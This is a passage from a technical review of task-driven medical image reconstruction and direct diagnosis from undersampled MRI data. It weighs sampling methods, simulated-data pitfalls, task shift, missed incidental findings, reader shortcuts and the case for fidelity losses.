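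Zhang and colleagues added a network to turn k-MTR's internal description into an image. At 4x acceleration, the resulting images had a PSNR of 38.2 dB, almost the same as the 38.3 dB of a dedicated reconstruction method. k-MTR had therefore kept nearly everything needed to form an image at this acceleration, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much less data a diagnosis needs than an image does.

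### Keeping the diagnosis and suppressing the image

Peng and colleagues put the choice between diagnosis and image into one formula. Their system, InfoMRI, looks for the sampling pattern that maximizes

$$I(Y;T) - \beta\, I(Y;X)$$

where $Y$ is the sampled data, $T$ is the answer to the task, $X$ is the full image and $I$ is mutual information. A negative $\beta$ rewards information about the image as well as the task. If $\beta$ is zero, only the task counts. A positive $\beta$ penalizes information about the image.

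Suppose line A provides 0.5 bits about the diagnosis and 3 bits about the image, while line B provides 0.4 bits about the diagnosis and 1 bit about the image. With $\beta = 0$, the system selects A. With $\beta = 0.1$, it selects B, because A scores $0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.2$ and B scores $0.4 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.3$.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real scans, so the program uses a lower bound:

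$$I(Y;T) \ge H(T) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(T\mid Y)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The uncertainty $H(T)$ does not depend on the sampling pattern, so raising the bound means lowering the cross-entropy. With a negative $\beta$, the method is much like training on a combined loss, except that the program also learns which samples to collect.

For a positive $\beta$, a lower bound on $I(Y;X)$ would not help, because the program has to make that quantity small. Peng and colleagues use the identity

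$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Once the image is known, the only uncertainty left in the samples comes from noise, and this amount is assumed to be fixed. The program can therefore suppress information about the image by choosing samples with low entropy $H(Y)$, meaning samples that vary little between patients.

They first tested a negative $\beta$ on outlining tasks. They compared it with SemuNet, which reconstructs an image and then outlines it, with both steps trained jointly.

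| Task | Acceleration | InfoMRI, Dice | SemuNet, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 8x | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Prostate | 32x | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| Brain tumor | 8x | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Brain tumor | 32x | 0.728 | 0.707 |

Forming an image first gave better results at 8x acceleration and worse results at 32x. Peng and colleagues also suggest that optimizing the image may not help with outlining, because Tackle outlined prostates better than SemuNet without optimizing the image. But SemuNet outlined brain tumors better than Tackle at all four accelerations.

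They then tested the image-suppressing mode on knee abnormalities. To see how much of the image could still be recovered, they trained a network to reconstruct it from the samples.

| Sampling | AUC at 16x | PSNR at 16x | AUC at 32x | PSNR at 32x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.897 | 22.6 dB | 0.885 | 19.6 dB |
| InfoMRI, task only | 0.921 | 25.4 dB | 0.916 | 24.0 dB |
| InfoMRI, image suppressed | 0.915 | 24.4 dB | 0.910 | 23.6 dB |

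Suppression reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also removed little of the image. At 32x it lowered PSNR by only 0.4 dB, which corresponds to about 11% more squared error. Peng and colleagues call this privacy protection, but PSNR does not measure whether someone could identify the patient. Their test also compared only sampling patterns, so it does not show whether a classifier reading a reconstructed image would do better or worse.

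### How simulated data can flatter the results

Singhal, Yen and their colleagues used k-space recorded by real scanners, but merged the signals from several coils into one and deleted lines afterward. In their 2025 study, Du and colleagues cropped the images and calculated new k-space from them, as Ju and colleagues did for brain scans. Peng and colleagues simulated all their data with a single coil.

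According to *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling*, real k-space contains correlated noise, errors in the scanner's sampling path and traces of coil sensitivity. K-space data calculated from a finished image have a clean relationship to it, which a network can exploit.

Missing phase can make the task easier still. If every pixel is a real number, the k-space samples on opposite sides of the center are mirror copies:

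$$M(-\mathbf{k}) = \overline{M(\mathbf{k})}$$

The bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Half of k-space then determines the other half, so a sampler that avoids mirrored pairs can collect as much independent data at 8x acceleration as one that samples only mirrored pairs collects at 4x. Peng and colleagues found that their sampler had learned to avoid such pairs. In a real scan, phase variations weaken the symmetry, so this strategy would probably help less. Zhang and colleagues add artificial phase, which makes their simulation more realistic in this respect, but they still plan to test on data from real multi-coil scanners.

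In *An imageless magnetic resonance framework for fast and cost-effective decision-making*, González-Cebrián, García-Cristóbal and colleagues (2025) skip k-space sampling and instead analyze one-dimensional signals from scans of about 3 seconds to answer narrow clinical questions. So far they have tested this on simulated multiple sclerosis lesions in digital brain phantoms.

### What is lost when no one can look

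A radiologist who sees an image can notice that the patient moved or that the software mistook a blood vessel for a lesion. If the software gives only a probability, such as 80%, the radiologist can't check for these errors, another doctor can't give an independent second opinion, and a surgeon can't see where a tear is.

Unexpected findings are also a problem. Software trained to detect ligament sprains cannot report a bone tumor, and the k-space lines it selected may contain too little of the tumor's signal for anyone to find it later. Saving the samples helps only if they can still produce a useful image. They could at k-MTR's 4x undersampling, but a system that suppresses the image is designed to make this harder.

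One compromise is to use direct diagnosis to decide who needs a full scan. Suppose Yen and colleagues' slice results for ACL sprains at 10% sampling, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 84%, also held for patients. In a group of 1,000 people, 36 with a sprain, the software would flag about 187, including 32 of the 36. If only those 187 went on to a full scan, the total number of samples would fall by 73%. The other 813 would go home without an image, including four with a sprain and any with a disease the software does not test for.

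## What can go wrong when an image is made for one task?

An image made for one diagnosis can be worse for another, and training a network for one task does not teach it to preserve signs of diseases that the task leaves out. A good task score may also depend on the reader network that the developers used in training. Researchers have tested several remedies, but mostly with software reading the images, and on simulated scans or ordinary photographs.

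### Using the image for a different task

Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much performance is lost when the task changes. They fine-tuned their CT denoiser to help detect a lung nodule that was always at the center of the image, then tested it on nodules that could be anywhere in the lung. They also did the reverse. In a second pair of tests, the observer had to decide whether a nodule was present and, if so, in which of two or four possible places. They trained a new observer for each new task, so any loss came from the images rather than from an observer trained for a different task.

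A denoiser trained on one task and tested on another always performed worse than a denoiser fine-tuned for the test task. The drop in performance was much larger when the network was trained on the easier task and tested on the harder one.

For example, suppose a lesion raises the brightness of a spot by 2, the noise at each spot has a standard deviation of 1, and the network can pass on only one number. If the lesion is always at the first spot, the network should pass on that spot's brightness. If the lesion could be at either of two spots, the best choice is the sum of their brightnesses. The table shows the resulting AUCs.

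| Network trained for | Lesion always at the first spot | Lesion at either spot |
|---|---|---|
| The first spot | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Either spot | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Training on the easy task costs 0.13 on the hard one, while training on the hard task costs 0.08 on the easy one.

Li and colleagues then increased the mismatch between training and testing in steps, with a task weight of 0.7. They trained on a nodule in a fixed place, then let the test nodule fall anywhere within a circle with a radius of 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 pixels. The gap from matched training widened as the circle grew, and also when they trained on two possible places and tested on up to six. At low task weights, task shift had an insignificant effect because the task had less influence on the images.

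These comparisons are with a network fine-tuned for the right task, so they do not show whether fine-tuning for the wrong task is worse than training on fidelity alone. An MRI experiment suggests that it can be. In *MOST*, Jeong, Chun and Lee (2024) trained a network to reconstruct brain scans at 4x acceleration, then fine-tuned it for four tasks in turn, each with its own frozen reader: outlining white matter, outlining tumors, classifying patients by sex and recognizing Alzheimer's disease.

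| Training | SSIM | White matter, Dice | Tumor, Dice | Sex, AUC | Alzheimer's, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity only | 0.977 | 0.861 | 0.564 | 0.983 | 0.800 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one task after another | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.445 | 0.976 | 0.812 |
| MOST | 0.971 | 0.938 | 0.642 | 0.983 | 0.813 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did slightly better on the last task, but tumor outlines were much worse than with the network trained only on fidelity. MOST avoided this by storing data from ten people in earlier tasks and reusing it in every third training step, and by adding a fidelity loss during the outlining tasks. Both helped, as tumor Dice fell to 0.604 without the stored data and to 0.622 without the fidelity loss. Storing data from only four people worked almost as well.

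MOST shows that one network can reconstruct images for several known tasks. Its tests used the same tasks and frozen readers as training, so they don't show that training on several tasks preserves accuracy on an unknown one. Some of the improvement may also have come from fine-tuning on scans like those in the tests, because the first stage of training used a different dataset from the four tasks.

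Choosing k-space samples for one task is harder to undo, because no later reconstruction can recover data the scanner did not collect. *Constrained Probabilistic Mask Learning for Task-specific Undersampled MRI Reconstruction* (2023) found that the best sampling pattern for outlining structures differed substantially from the best pattern for image quality.

### Diseases nobody was looking for

Scans often reveal something unrelated to the reason for taking them. *Beyond the heart* (2025) covers 3,295 CT scans of the heart's arteries at one hospital. Radiologists reported a potentially significant finding outside the heart and blood vessels in 25.3% of patients, including a possible cancer in 8.5%. Only 113 of the 281 patients with a possible cancer had follow-up, which confirmed cancer in 32. The scans therefore detected cancer in 1.0% of all patients if none of the 168 without follow-up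 had it, and in 2.4% if they had it at the same rate as those with follow-up.

Lung cancer screening similarly finds other diseases. *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years* reports that 525 of 114,430 people screened in England (0.46%) had a different cancer and 12.1% had moderate or severe emphysema. *Significant Incidental Findings in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Gareen, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) covers 26,445 people in a US trial who had up to three yearly scans. Of these people, 6.8% had a finding that might indicate cancer outside the lungs. In the year after a scan with such a finding, 3.0% were diagnosed with cancer outside the lungs, compared with 1.3% after other scans.

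How often scans show incidental findings depends on the patients, the part of the body and what counts as a finding. *Prevalens av incidentella fynd vid datortomografi av thorax och buk* (Li, Lagrange and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 European studies of chest and abdominal CT. The rate was 3.4% for abdominal scans in a general group of patients, but among people who had fallen, whose average age was 82, it was 75% for chest scans and 79% for abdominal scans. *Incidental findings associated with MRI of the hand and wrist* reported that 22.9% of 2,138 scans showed something unexpected, but only 3.1% showed something that required further tests or treatment.

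Many unexpected findings are harmless, and following them up costs money, causes worry and may involve more radiation, so seeing fewer of them would have some benefits. But a reconstruction network would remove serious findings along with the harmless ones. At Duke University, 11% of unexpected findings led to a cancer diagnosis and 5% to the discovery of a treatable blood-vessel abnormality, according to *When to respond to incidental findings*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America.

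A single-task loss does not penalize a network for losing findings outside that task. If developers train a heart CT network with a reader that ignores the lungs, the task loss is the same whether the image shows a real lung nodule, erases it or adds a false one.

Fidelity training provides a reason, though a weak one, because a small lesion has little effect on the average error. If a nodule covers 50 pixels of a 512 × 512 image and is 100 HU brighter than the lung around it, erasing it adds

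$$\frac{50 \times 100^2}{512^2} = 1.9\ \text{HU}^2$$

to the mean squared error. A combined loss retains this small penalty, but it matters less as the task weight rises.

The risk of losing findings outside the network's task is unknown. Li and colleagues tested their network only on lung nodules, Sefercioglu and colleagues only on the liver and its tumors, and Rahman and colleagues only on heart defects. A developer could measure the risk by inserting lung nodules into the scans given to a heart network and counting how many remain visible in its images.

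### When the score depends on the reader

A reader network's score is a stand-in for a doctor's accuracy, and a reconstruction network can raise it in ways that don't help a doctor. Suppose a reader gives each of 10,000 pixels a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight raises the total by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10$$

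A total of −5 (a 0.7% probability of disease) becomes +5 (a 99.3% probability). No one could see the change to the image on a scale of 255 gray levels, and it adds only 0.01 to the MSE. Researchers call a small change designed to alter a network's output an adversarial perturbation. Training on the reader's error gives a reconstruction network the derivatives it needs to produce such a perturbation.

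A reconstruction network that detected a lesion in the raw data could therefore encode the detection in the image as an invisible pattern. The reader model would give the right answer, but a radiologist would see no lesion. A fidelity term would hardly discourage this, because the pattern adds so little error. The example shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that trained networks do it.

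Such perturbations can also target reconstruction networks. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes an attack meant to make an MRI reconstruction show a specific detail that is not in the patient. It found neural networks vulnerable, while some earlier studies had found them resilient. Researchers also disagree about whether classical methods are safer.

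Testing the images with a different reader can show whether a gain is specific to one reader. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) did this with ordinary photographs in *Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing*. They used a combined loss and a frozen reader to train networks to sharpen or denoise the photographs, then measured how accurately other readers recognized the objects. The table shows the results for sharpening.

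| Reader used in training | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | VGG-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fidelity only) | 52.6% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 61.8% | 66.7% | 58.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.3% | 67.3% | 59.1% |
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 64.8% | 61.9% |

Every reader did best on images from the network it had helped to train, but most of the benefit carried over to other readers. VGG-16 gained 8 percentage points when ResNet-18 was the training reader, about two-thirds of what it gained when it was the training reader itself. The benefit also extended to kinds of object absent from training and, in most cases, to networks that locate objects. One exception was on denoised photographs, where training with ResNet-18 lowered the score of a VGG-16 detector from 65.7 to 64.1.

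These results make it less likely that the gain was a quirk of one network, but the networks could share quirks because they had all trained on the same collection of photographs. Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to different networks having similar boundaries between answers, a kind of analysis they took from research on why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. So a gain that transfers to other software need not help a person. At the highest task weight, extra textures appeared in the photographs and accuracy fell slightly.

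In medical images, the transfer can fail completely, as it did with some of the jointly trained liver images of Sefercioglu and colleagues.

A reader can also use shortcuts, which are features that accompany a disease in the training data without being signs of it. For example, a reader might recognize a collapsed lung partly by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A reconstruction network trained with this reader would be rewarded for keeping the drain sharp, even if the faint edge of the lung disappeared. Patients whose collapsed lung no one had noticed yet would be the most likely to suffer, because they have no drain.

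Medical AI has a well-documented problem with shortcuts, which are image features that correlate with a diagnosis in the training data but are not signs of the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that networks built like those in recent studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts. One cause was that the images with and without COVID-19 came from different datasets. The same shortcuts may also work on images from other hospitals, so testing on outside data can fail to reveal the problem.

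*Mask of Truth* looked for shortcuts by covering parts of medical images and measuring whether networks could still make the diagnosis. The AUCs gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in glaucoma detection, where the researchers suspect shortcuts could still be hidden. A map of the areas a network relies on may not show whether it uses a shortcut either, because it could be using the wrong feature within the correct area.

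*RoentMod* describes a more direct test, in which software adds signs of one disease to a chest X-ray that had none. Existing diagnostic networks then gave higher probabilities for other diseases too. The software may have added signs of those diseases by accident, but the test could still help developers screen a diagnostic network before using it to train a reconstruction network.

### Scarce and mistaken labels

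Fidelity training does not require patient diagnoses, and it may not even require matched pairs of scans. Çukur and colleagues describe methods that learn from full scans without matching undersampled ones, and others that learn from undersampled scans alone.

Training a reconstruction model for a diagnostic task usually requires raw or degraded data and a label for the same patient, and datasets with both are rare. Sefercioglu and colleagues found no dataset with outlined tumors and matching low-dose and full-dose CT scans, so they simulated the low-dose scans. Jeong and colleagues simulated scans with a single receiver coil because few datasets combine labels with data from several coils. Wohlrapp and colleagues add that adequate diagnostic software may not exist for every task.

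A wrong label can train the network to make a tumor harder to see. For the simple reader that adds up weighted pixels, the task derivative was $(p-d)\,w_i$. Suppose this reader gives a scan with a small tumor a tumor probability of $p = 0.7$. If the label is correct, $d$ is 1 and the derivative is $-0.3\,w_i$, so training makes the tumor more visible to the reader. If the expert who labeled the scan overlooked the tumor, $d$ is 0 and the derivative is $+0.7\,w_i$, so training makes the tumor fainter. Correct labels may outweigh occasional mistakes. But if the experts at one hospital regularly overlook a certain kind of tumor, the network learns to make that kind fainter.

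Liu and colleagues tested a way to train without labels for the new images, rewarding the network when the reader gave the same output for the processed photograph as for the reference. With sharpening, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 52.6% to 61.3%, almost as much as training with labels. With denoising, it did not help ResNet-18, whose accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 61.9% for fidelity alone and 65.1% with labels. The method still requires a trained reader, and any mistake the reader makes on the reference image becomes part of the target.

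### Images that look unfamiliar

Radiologists may distrust an image with unusual contrast or texture, sometimes for good reason. Brightness on CT has a physical meaning, and an abnormally dark liver can be a sign of fatty liver disease. *Beyond the heart* reports fatty liver in 4.5% of its patients, all of whom had come for a heart scan. If a network changed the brightness of the liver to make tumors stand out, it could hide this disease or make a healthy liver look fatty.

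But radiologists' first impressions of an image don't reliably predict how accurately they will read it. In the 2022 liver study by Jensen and colleagues, radiologists rated the low-dose network images higher but found fewer small metastases in them. Conversely, an unfamiliar image could be more useful than it looks. Studies with radiologists would show whether they can learn to use such images.

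Another option is to keep a conventional image beside the task-specific one. Liu and colleagues tested this by training one network for fidelity alone and a second to convert its output into a version for software. The software's error did not affect the first network, so the image for people was unchanged. For sharpened photographs, ResNet-18's accuracy was 63.0% on the software version, compared with 61.8% when one image served both purposes.

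This arrangement deals with unfamiliar appearance and gives radiologists an image that the task did not influence. But the second network cannot recover anything that the first one erased. Hospitals would do better to make both images directly from the scanner's measurements. Staff would also need a rule for when the software reports a lesion that the radiologist cannot see in the conventional image.

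### The case for fidelity when the task is unknown

A hospital can't list every question that doctors will use a scan to answer. Doctors may compare it with another scan years later, or send it to a specialist who is looking for something else. If nothing is known about the task, there is a mathematical argument for minimizing mean squared error.

Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the difference between the reconstruction and the reference, and consider a reader that adds up the $n$ pixels with weights $\mathbf{w}$. The error in its total is $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{e}$. If $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared error is

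$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{e})^2\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2 = \text{MSE}$$

Minimizing MSE therefore minimizes the average error over all such readers, weighted equally. A very low MSE also ensures that no finding above a certain size and contrast has been completely erased, including findings nobody thought of. Erasing the lung nodule in the earlier example adds 1.9 HU² to the MSE, so an image with an RMSE below 1.4 HU cannot have lost it completely.

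Medical tasks are not spread evenly over all possible patterns of weights, which weakens the argument. Most patterns look like random noise and correspond to no disease, while many important tasks depend on small, compact spots. The protection also disappears at larger errors. With an RMSE of 10 HU, an image could lose the nodule and still have a lower error than another image that shows it. Schönlieb and Shumaylov give an example from CT with a limited range of viewing angles, in which a trained network had better PSNR and SSIM but hallucinated structures.

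Combining fidelity and task terms in one loss retains some of this general protection and is the best-tested remedy. In Liu and colleagues' denoising experiment, the smallest task weight lowered PSNR only from 31.24 to 31.18 dB but raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 61.9% to 64.4%. Li and colleagues also improved nodule detection with little loss of fidelity. Neither experiment shows that the remaining fidelity term is strong enough to preserve signs of an unexpected disease. Testing that would require images of diseases that the developers had not used for training or for choosing the task weight.
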